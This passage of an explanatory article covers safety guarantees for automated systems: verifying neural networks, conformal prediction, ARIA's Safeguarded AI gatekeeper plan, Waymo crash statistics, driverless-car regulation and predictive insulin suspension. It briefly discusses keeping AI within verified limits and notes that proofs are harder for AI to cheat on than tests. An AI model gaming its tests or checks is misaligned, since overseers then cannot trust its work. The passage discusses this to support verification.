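Even a perfect verifier needs a precise statement of the property to be proved. "The car stays at least 2 metres from the car ahead" is easy to write as a formula about positions. "The network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one" is hard to write this way, because the network's input is an array of pixel values and no formula picks out the arrays that show a pedestrian. Such a formula would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume, a person half hidden by a van and a woman pushing a bicycle, but exclude a life-size figure on a bus advertisement. It would itself detect pedestrians,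 so the network would be unnecessary.

One of the easier things to prove about a neural network is that small changes in brightness don't alter its answer for a particular image. Such a proof can hold even if the answer is wrong. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) makes the broader point that rules relating a system's inputs to its outputs can define this kind of robustness but not physical safety, which depends on what happens in the world.

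Another option is to replace the question with a geometric one, as Perception Simplex does by looking for any obstacle above a certain height. Engineers can specify this requirement and prove that a system meets it. The requirement is easier to specify because it doesn't distinguish dangerous obstacles from harmless ones, so a cloud of steam or a plastic bag may cause a false activation.

### Capping the miss rate with data

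Conformal prediction uses labelled examples instead of a definition to turn any detector's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. It assumes nothing about how the detector works, but it does assume that future cases are like the labelled examples, meaning that all the cases were equally likely to occur in any order.

Suppose a detector gives a danger score to each of 99 real emergencies that engineers have recorded. The engineers set the car to brake whenever a new score is at least as high as the fifth lowest of these. The score of the next emergency is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is at most 5 in 100. In general, with n recorded emergencies and the threshold at the kth lowest score, the chance is at most k/(n + 1).

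Nothing in this calculation involves harmless situations. The table shows three invented detectors, each with its own threshold set in this way.

| Detector | Chance of missing an emergency | False activations per 1,000 harmless encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 0.1 |
| Mediocre | 5% | 100 |
| Random scores | 5% | 950 |

The guarantee caps the miss rate and is the same for all three. Even a detector that assigns scores at random meets it, by braking for almost everything. Engineers could instead set the threshold using harmless recordings, which would cap false activations but not the miss rate. One threshold can cap both only if the detector separates dangerous situations from harmless ones well enough.

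With a weaker detector, the car could use two thresholds. It would brake fully above the upper one, which caps false activations, and do nothing below the lower one, which caps the emergencies it ignores. In between, it would slow gently. A worse detector would make the car slow down more often, but the cap on false emergency stops would still hold.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of emergencies happen at night, a detector that misses 1 per cent by day and 21 per cent at night has an overall miss rate of 5 per cent. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, for instance when the company moves to a new city or fits a new camera.

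Lowering the cap on the chance of a miss to 1 in 1,000 requires recordings of at least 999 emergencies. At one emergency per 2,000 hours, the rate assumed in an earlier example, collecting them would take about 2 million hours of driving. Simulating emergencies costs less, but the guarantee then covers only simulated ones.

### A car that never moves

A proof that a car never hits the one ahead may hold for a car that never moves. In the highway problem, the check that Prebet and colleagues derived for a car following another always permits braking. A network that always output "brake" would therefore pass their verification, even though it would stop the car in the middle of the highway.

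The specification must also require the car to make progress. This requirement has to be conditional, because a fallen tree could make an unconditional one, such as arriving within 20 minutes, impossible to meet. For example, if the road ahead has been clear for three seconds, the car must speed up to at least 80 per cent of the limit. Engineers can add a condition on false activations, such as never braking harder than 3 metres per second squared while the gap is above the required minimum.

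Both conditions depend on perception. A car that wrongly detects an obstacle satisfies the rule while standing still, because it has not detected a clear road. To rule this out, the specification has to refer to whether the road is actually clear, which brings back the problem of defining a pedestrian.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with the hope that advanced AI could build all three parts of a guarantee. In Dalrymple's plan, some AI models would help experts write safety requirements and a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid. Others would train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the requirements. People would audit the mathematical model and the requirements, and a simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the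 AI that found it.

Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper because it would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. It includes a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails verification, as in Simplex. The plan originally required strict proofs, but after public feedback Dalrymple widened it to accept some estimates that are certain to be correct only as the amount of computation approaches infinity.

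The example specification limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Which harms count depends on what doing nothing means. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), it means leaving the driver in control, so a false activation that causes a rear-end crash counts as harm, but a missed emergency doesn't, because the pedestrian would have been hit anyway. For a driverless car, it might mean staying parked, and then every injury the car causes counts. Under either definition, a system that never acts meets the specification, so the programme also wanted a measure of how well the system does its job.

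In 2025 ARIA announced funding for nine teams to study applications. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes a £460,000 project on using advanced AI models in automated driving. The project is limited to simulation and will produce a safety case compatible with existing car standards. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to help balance the British grid. Its researchers say that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting learned controllers for this.

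The health projects have less to do with emergencies. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the clinical trial company Lindus Health is working with Oxford on software that recommends trial designs, and another team is modelling drug supply chains.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled the strand that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than expected, so most of the abilities the money was meant to create would probably arrive without it. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

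ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, although the existing projects continue. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a general chatbot. This relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption that proved wrong. The programme turned to cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent, and is funding eight projects there with £22 million.

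Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, adds that international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The £18 million now goes to tools that help AI write and check proofs. ARIA decided on this change of direction before Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director. The plan still mentions energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but the programme ends in 2027.

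### Proofs about software

The shift to software makes sense because AI may greatly reduce the work of proving properties of software. Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, held up when experts in a US defence programme attacked them on real systems such as a helicopter, but that the effort of verification had always scaled poorly with program size. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can reduce this effort by helping to produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

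A proof is also a stricter target for an AI system than tests are. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof is much harder to cheat on, because it has to cover every case, not only the tested ones. For example, a proof of memory safety shows that no input within its stated conditions can make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't.

Proofs like these could prevent some of the failures in cars. Paccar recalled trucks because their software failed to save a radar setting and went back to a wrong default. "The software loads the last saved value" is a precise statement that engineers could prove about a program, and trying to prove it would have revealed the bug.

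In Uber's Tempe software, by contrast, the one-second pause and the limit on how fast braking could build up were the company's choices, not bugs. A proof that the software followed its design would have confirmed that it waited one second before braking for Elaine Herzberg, but would not have shown that the pause was a bad idea.

### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and others call the general approach guaranteed safe AI. Its supporters believe we can model the relevant part of the world, specify safety in that model, find the proofs, and end up with a system worth using, while critics doubt each of these claims.

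A proof doesn't require a perfect model of the world. The highway proof covers every front driver within certain limits without predicting what any of them will do. Dalrymple wanted applications where the science is settled and the only difficulty is the number of parts involved, which suits a power grid better than a city street. On streets the critics have the stronger case. A model that allows for everything a pedestrian might do leaves the car unable to move, and one that rules out unusual behaviour fails when someone behaves unusually. Supporters want software to check during operation that the world still matches the model. That is sensible, but in the highway study the model was a poor match even for a simulator designed for the same problem.

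Both sides are partly right about specification. A collision, an overdose and an overloaded power line are easy to define in a model that includes the right quantities. It is harder to decide what the sensors are looking at or to choose an acceptable level of risk. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds social scientists to study how the people affected could help choose them.

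Critics say that proofs about real systems take too long to be practical. Supporters have the best prospects of answering this objection, because better AI could greatly weaken it for ordinary software. It is harder to answer for large neural networks, which nobody designed to be easy to reason about. The practical approach is to prove things about a monitor that checks each of the network's actions, but monitors cause false activations and reduce performance.

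There has been little testing of whether guaranteed systems can compete with unrestricted AI. Dalrymple hoped that they could deliver more than 5 per cent of its economic value within 15 years. In the highway study, the protected network performed nearly as well behind a hard-braking car as the unprotected one did in normal traffic. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation with one lane. The best test would have been a guaranteed system doing a real job in an industry such as energy, but ARIA has dropped the phase meant to lead to one.

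### What a proof can carry in a safety case

A safety case for a car contains many separate claims, and a proof can support some of them completely and others not at all.

| Claim in the safety case | Can a proof carry it? |
|---|---|
| The braking software does what its design requires | Yes, if engineers can state the design precisely |
| The car won't hit the one ahead if sensor errors, road grip and other drivers stay within stated limits | Yes |
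| The monitor never brakes hard while the measured gap is long enough | Yes |
| The network detects 999 pedestrians in 1,000 | No, this takes labelled data, and conformal prediction can give a bound for similar conditions |
| Sensor errors, road grip and other drivers do stay within the limits | No, this takes measurements on the road |
| The remaining risk and the number of false activations are acceptable | No, this is a judgement |

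The claims about limits matter most, because a car proved not to crash while every assumption holds can crash only when an assumption fails. Its crash rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail. If sensor errors exceed their limit once in 10,000 hours, the road is more slippery than assumed once in 5,000, and another driver brakes harder than assumed once in 50,000, the car will crash at most once in about 3,100 hours on average.

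That is 16 times the average human driver's rate of injury crashes, which Weast puts at one in 50,000 hours. The car would probably do much better, since most failed assumptions cause no crash. For example, a slippery road is harmless when nobody ahead is braking. But the proof can't show how much better, so the developer needs evidence from driving.

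## How much evidence shows that a self-driving car is safe enough?

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on what "safe enough" means. Regulators and companies use three standards: the car crashes less often than human drivers, it poses no unreasonable risk, or it drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person.

These can lead to different conclusions about the same car. Waymo's robotaxis crash far less often than people do, yet they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but most of the violations came after the company said that every car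 had the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Waymo easily meets the standard of crashing less often than people, because passing a school bus doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits someone. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people over some distance, including two children getting off school buses, while self-driving cars would kill 20 over the same distance, including six such children. Anyone who looks only at the total should approve the cars, since they would save 80 lives, even though three times as many children would die at school buses.

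Whether those six deaths are an unreasonable risk is a matter of judgement. ISO 26262, an international standard for car electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Most people would probably call a risk unreasonable if the company could remove it at modest cost. But developers usually write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they help decide which risks count as unreasonable.

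The cars in the example fail the "competent and careful driver" standard if regulators apply it to each situation, but pass if they apply it to driving as a whole. Proposed guidance on the UN's new rules leaves this choice open and treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Makers may use data on real drivers, a model of a reference driver or rules of good behaviour, with no presumption that any of these is better. A maker must explain its choice, but it could still choose the comparison that makes its car look best.

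Requiring the car to match a careful person in every situation would be too strict, because it would keep the cars in the example off the road and 80 more people would die. It seems better to use the overall crash rate to decide whether a car may drive, and to treat each situation where it does worse than a careful person as a defect the company must fix. US recalls work roughly like this, though the school bus case shows that a fix can fail.

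### How far must a car drive?

Suppose a car has a small, constant chance r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). After n miles without a fatal crash, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of r that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

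The US death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many miles without a death would show that a car's rate is below a given level with 95% confidence. They divide 3 by that rate. For a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death.

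A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the company needs 395 million miles in total. After two, it becomes about 6.3, and the company needs 525 million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a test would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires about 96 deaths. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before launch and would need other methods.

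A year later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed a much stricter standard. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours and argued that society would want machines to be 1,000 times safer, or one death per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, the figure they gave. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive three times that distance, 90 billion miles, without a death to show that its cars met the standard. Regulators have not asked for a thousandfold improvement.

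Both calculations assumed that developers would gather the evidence before launch. Instead, Waymo launched first, and its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences it publishes.

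| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain the gap. Even if Waymo's true average over this distance were nine serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent.

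Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.

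Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that has one car in each of its crashes should compare its rate with the 3.3 figure. Critics who use 1.9 instead make robotaxis look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as they are.

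Waymo has an interest in the result, and several of its choices can be questioned. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the expected injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The "serious injury or death" count depends on police reports, and Waymo leaves out cases that are still awaiting one.

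A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answered this by comparing Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has a similar figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

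The best independent check is a study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which was partly a matter of judgement. This criterion removed more than three quarters of the reported crashes and left 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

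The IIHS results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting probably raises its human benchmark, since people crash more often in dense districts. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the measured advantage a lot.

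No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the others' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that relatively few of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but not that the company crashes less often than human drivers do.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At least one crash involving a Waymo has been fatal. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after a passing car hit him, according to *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on the federal crash records.

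At the average driver's rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if the motorcyclist's death was the only one, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have had one death or none about 16 per cent of the time. The upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 4.7 ÷ 271.3 million, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the average driver's rate. So the record doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

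The national rate is only a rough benchmark, since it includes country roads and freeways. It also spreads each death in a two-car crash over the mileage of both cars, while a death in a crash between a Waymo and another car is counted in full against Waymo's miles. This makes Waymo look slightly worse by comparison. However, about 30 per cent of US road deaths involve a drunk driver. If we compared Waymo with sober drivers, the benchmark would fall to about 0.85 deaths per 100 million miles, and a company would need to drive about 350 million miles without a death to show that it met that benchmark.

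The fall in serious injuries is still good evidence that deaths will fall too, because the same sorts of crashes cause both. It would be misleading only if Waymo's cars had a rare kind of failure that kills people but seldom causes lesser injuries.

### Errors that leave a trace

Front-to-rear crashes matter most for judging false activations. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A car that keeps its distance can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little about an inattentive driver behind, so the share of front-to-rear crashes would rise even if Waymo's cars never braked needlessly. Needless braking would raise the share further, and Waymo's summary doesn't include how many of these crashes followed a sudden stop. But Waymo still had 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than expected from human drivers,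 so false activations don't seem to have made its cars worse than human drivers even in this type of crash.

Crash counts miss other harms from stopping. Waymo says its figures include any vehicle that runs into a stopped robotaxi. To match the police data, they leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, so they would miss a driver swerving round a stopped Waymo and hitting a cyclist. They also would not include the 40-minute delay that stopped Waymos caused to an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut.

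A company can count false activations much more easily than missed emergencies. The car records every command to brake hard, along with what its sensors were detecting, so engineers can replay the scene and judge whether there was any danger. They may disagree about some cases, but they know which scenes to review. If the car failed to detect a pedestrian, its log records an empty road. Usually she steps back or another driver makes room, so there is no crash and engineers have no reason to review the scene.

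Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives ten hours a day, brakes falsely once every 1,000 hours and crashes because of a missed emergency once every million hours. On average, the company sees ten false activations a day, so after ten days it can measure their rate to within about 20 per cent. It sees one crash from a missed emergency every 100 days. Engineers can look for misses that ended harmlessly by running larger, slower models over the recordings. These models can use later images, in which a pedestrian the car missed may be in full view, but they may share the car's blind spots.

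Making the braking less sensitive reduces complaints within a week, while the harm may take a year to show up. This delay could push a company towards a car that intervenes too little. Fear of a catastrophe pushes the other way, since Cruise lost its permit after one crash.

### New software, old evidence

Every software update weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version of the software. Waymo's figures pool every version it has used since it began driving without people in the cars. The company says, correctly, that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. It also says that researchers pool different versions of automatic emergency braking in the same way.

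Waymo's growth helps, because recent miles make up much of the total. It had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so it drove more than a third of its total in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million miles a month. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes, and Waymo has about 11. If an update doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, the company would probably notice within a month or two. But human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a month without a death is almost no evidence about Waymo's fatality rate. Collecting 250 million miles with a single software version would take about 15 months, and no company will go that long without an update.

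Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of safety, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. But it is hard to know which parts an update has changed. Terrosi and colleagues found that improving a learned driver can make its safety monitor less effective. Developers replay recorded drives and run simulations with each new version to look for such effects.

### Simulating rare events

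A simulator can cover many more miles than a fleet, but simulating ordinary traffic wastes most of the computation because dangerous events are rare. Engineers therefore make these events artificially common and then correct the results for the change, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose that in real traffic the car ahead brakes as hard as it can in one encounter in 10,000. Engineers program a simulator to make it do this in half of encounters, 5,000 times as often. They run 1,000 encounters, and 40 end in a crash, all after hard braking. The estimated real crash rate is 40 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or eight per million encounters. Without this method, they would have needed about five million simulated encounters to see 40 crashes.

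In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the car to attempt dangerous manoeuvres when they mattered most. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The result depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the car ahead really brakes that hard in one encounter in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. If simulated cameras work better than real ones in low sun, the simulated car will avoid crashes that the real one would have. The method also tests only hazards that somebody has put into the simulator. An engineer who never thought of a pedestrian trapped under the car would not have discovered that it could be dangerous for Cruise's cars to pull over after a crash, however many encounters the computer ran. Developers can compare the simulator's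 predictions for common events, such as moderately hard braking, with the fleet's logs. Agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the simulator is right about rare events.

Waymo also uses simulation as evidence on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that Waymo's cars would prevent many deaths. But the reconstructions include only crashes that people have had, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

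### Putting the safety case together

Four standards shape the safety case for a driverless car.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm from faults in a car's electronics and software | Paccar's trucks lost a radar setting |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm when nothing is broken but the system can't cope with the situation | Uber's car never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian |
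| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors specific to machine learning, such as gaps in training data | A detector has learned from too few people walking at night |
| UL 4600 (2020) | The safety case for the whole driverless vehicle | The argument that ties all of this together |

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in situations where it could do so, and how easily someone could regain control of the car. Hazards with higher ratings require more rigorous development. Needless full braking counts as a hazard, and it gets a higher rating in a driverless car than in an ordinary one because there is no driver to cancel it.

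None of the four sets an acceptable number of deaths or needless stops. Under UL 4600, for instance, developers choose their own criteria, justify them, and keep checking after launch whether their safety argument still holds.

Different kinds of evidence can fill each other's gaps. In the earlier example, a formal proof showed that a car could crash only when one of the proof's assumptions failed, which happened at most once in about 3,100 hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day reaches that total in about three days, so it can measure how often the assumptions fail. If engineers then simulated such failures and found that one in 500 led to an injury crash, the combined estimate would be one injury crash in about 1.5 million hours, a rate 30 times lower than Weast's figure for human drivers.

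The one in 500 is the weakest number because it depends on the simulator. If that estimate is ten times too optimistic, the car is only three times safer than a human driver. The fleet would then have an injury crash about every 155 days instead of every four years, so the company would learn of its mistake fairly soon. A monitor's coverage enters the argument in the same way, and the developer has to measure it again after each update. The developer can count needless stops directly from the logs.

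A safety case can still be wrong if it leaves out a hazard. The developer usually writes it and wants to launch, so independent review is important.

### What the law requires

The UN rules of June 2026 come in two forms. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The other is a global technical regulation, which the United States helped to write. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to put it into its own law and has to give reasons if it doesn't.

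Both rely more on a safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the technical regulation sets no single performance figure. This approach suits a technology that fails in unexpected ways, but it makes the outcome depend on how good the assessors are.

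The draft UN regulation addresses needless stopping through a requirement on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to make clear that a car may still join a motorway or wait to turn across traffic, even if others have to adjust their speed. It gives no figure, like the UN rule on false reactions in AEB.

The EU regulation that already applies requires the system to be free of unreasonable safety risks and not to disrupt traffic. The 2022 text suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at 20 mph.

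Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer because of them. A car that matched careful drivers on average but did badly at school crossings could still meet both aims. To gain approval, a car must also be able to drive legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences. That requirement may cover some obstruction of traffic, but the Act sets no limit on needless stops. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

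China has been more specific about fallbacks. Under its mandatory standard, which applies to new models from July 2027, a car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic when its human backup fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported more data and had independent assessors check their safety in return for easier exemptions from existing rules. NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), industry groups had told the agency that the reporting would be too much trouble, and it concluded that few companies would join. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, had asked for the programme to be mandatory, so that companies could not have declined to join.

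On the same day, NHTSA proposed to allow driverless cars without a brake pedal. They would still have to meet the existing limits on stopping distance, but the agency would measure it from the moment the computer commands the car to brake. This would test the brakes but not the computer's decision to use them, which is where Uber's car failed.

For now, the federal government relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It can act on needless stops if it treats them as a safety defect. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. The agency is also working with an industry body on a first national performance standard, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would set enforceable rules for dealing with emergency crews.

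None of these laws or drafts limits how many needless stops a car may make per million miles. Regulators could at least require companies to report the number of these stops, with the mileage, in the same way as crashes. The companies already have the data, and reporting it would let outsiders check whether a fall in crashes came with a rise in needless stops.

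## How is the balance struck in health care?

In medicine, one instrument can sometimes measure the harm from both kinds of error. A glucose sensor under the skin shows within minutes whether an insulin pump has let blood sugar fall too low or rise too high. By contrast, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may have no record that the pedestrian was there.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into cells. Many wear a pump that delivers a small background dose all day and larger doses at meals. The usual target for blood sugar is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Severely low blood sugar can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. High blood sugar does most of its damage over years, but a long enough gap in insulin leads to ketoacidosis, which can also kill, so switching the pump off does not put it in a safe state.

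### Suspending insulin

The pump's version of emergency braking is to suspend insulin. The simplest pumps do this once glucose is already low. Vettoretti and Facchinetti (2019) explain in *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* that this can shorten a period of low glucose but not prevent it, because insulin injected under the skin takes about an hour to reach its peak in the blood.

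Newer insulin pumps suspend insulin when they predict that glucose will fall too low. If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute, a straight-line forecast puts it at 74 mg/dL in half an hour, so a pump that acts on any forecast below 80 mg/dL suspends insulin now. Straight-line forecasts follow the sensor's noise too closely, so later systems use a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against the value predicted from earlier ones.

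A needless suspension of an insulin pump raises blood sugar because the liver keeps releasing glucose while insulin levels fall. The rise is delayed, as is the benefit of a necessary suspension, because insulin withheld at 2 a.m. is still missing from the blood at 3 a.m., when the pump may already have restarted.

*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 insulin suspensions in ten people who ate nothing to raise their glucose. None led to hypoglycemia, and in the 35 cases where researchers could measure the effect, glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL. As with a car that brakes hard and hits nothing, we can't tell how many of the 52 were necessary. But the average unnecessary suspension did little harm, since a rise of 23 takes someone from 90 to 113, well within the target range.

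### How far ahead to look

An insulin pump that forecasts further ahead has more time to act, but its forecasts are less accurate. Bruce Buckingham's research group tried a forecast horizon of 70 minutes on people sleeping at home, then revised the system and cut the horizon to 30 minutes. Vettoretti and Facchinetti report the results.

| | 70-minute horizon | 30-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a low, without suspension | 26% | 30% |
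| Nights with a low, with suspension | 19% | 16% |
| Average morning glucose, without suspension | 125 mg/dL | 133 mg/dL |
| Average morning glucose, with suspension | 158 mg/dL | 144 mg/dL |

The first version prevented about a quarter of the nights with low glucose and raised morning glucose by 33 mg/dL. The second, which used a shorter horizon, prevented nearly half and raised morning glucose by only 11 mg/dL. The better prevention is surprising because a shorter horizon should miss more lows. One possible explanation is that the first version could suspend insulin for at most three hours a night and used up some of that time on false alarms.

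The group also changed other settings, so the results can't be attributed to the horizon alone. The revised pump never suspended insulin when glucose was above 230 mg/dL, and it restarted as soon as glucose began to rise. It also ignored sudden drops of 40 mg/dL or more between readings, which are often caused by the sleeper lying on the sensor.

An earlier version combined five forecasting methods by vote. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* reports that suspending insulin when two methods predicted a low prevented 84 per cent of night-time lows, compared with 60 per cent when three had to agree. Requiring three gave fewer false alarms, as stricter voting between sensors does in a car.

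The commercial systems are close to Buckingham's second version. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Medtronic's latest suspension software, which forecasts 30 minutes ahead. The low limit can be anywhere from 50 to 90 mg/dL. A suspension lasts between 30 minutes and two hours, and the wearer can end it at any time. The two-hour maximum limits the harm from a false activation, even when the forecast is badly wrong. A truck that stops in its lane for a phantom obstacle has no such limit unless the driver intervenes.

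A pump can also brake gently. *Brakes*, an algorithm from the University of Virginia, starts reducing the background dose when average glucose over the last 15 minutes is below 120 and falling. It delivers a share of the normal dose equal to

1 / (1 + ΓR)

where R is a standard measure of glucose risk, close to zero at 112 mg/dL and rising steeply below that, and Γ (gamma) sets how strongly the pump reacts for a given patient. With Γ at 1, the pump gives about two thirds of the dose at 100 mg/dL, a little over a third at 90 and a ninth at 70. Like the gradual braking that Mobileye proposed, this response is mild enough to begin early.

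### What the trials found

Suspending insulin protects only against low glucose. Automated insulin delivery also raises the dose when glucose is high, although in most systems the wearer still has to enter meals.

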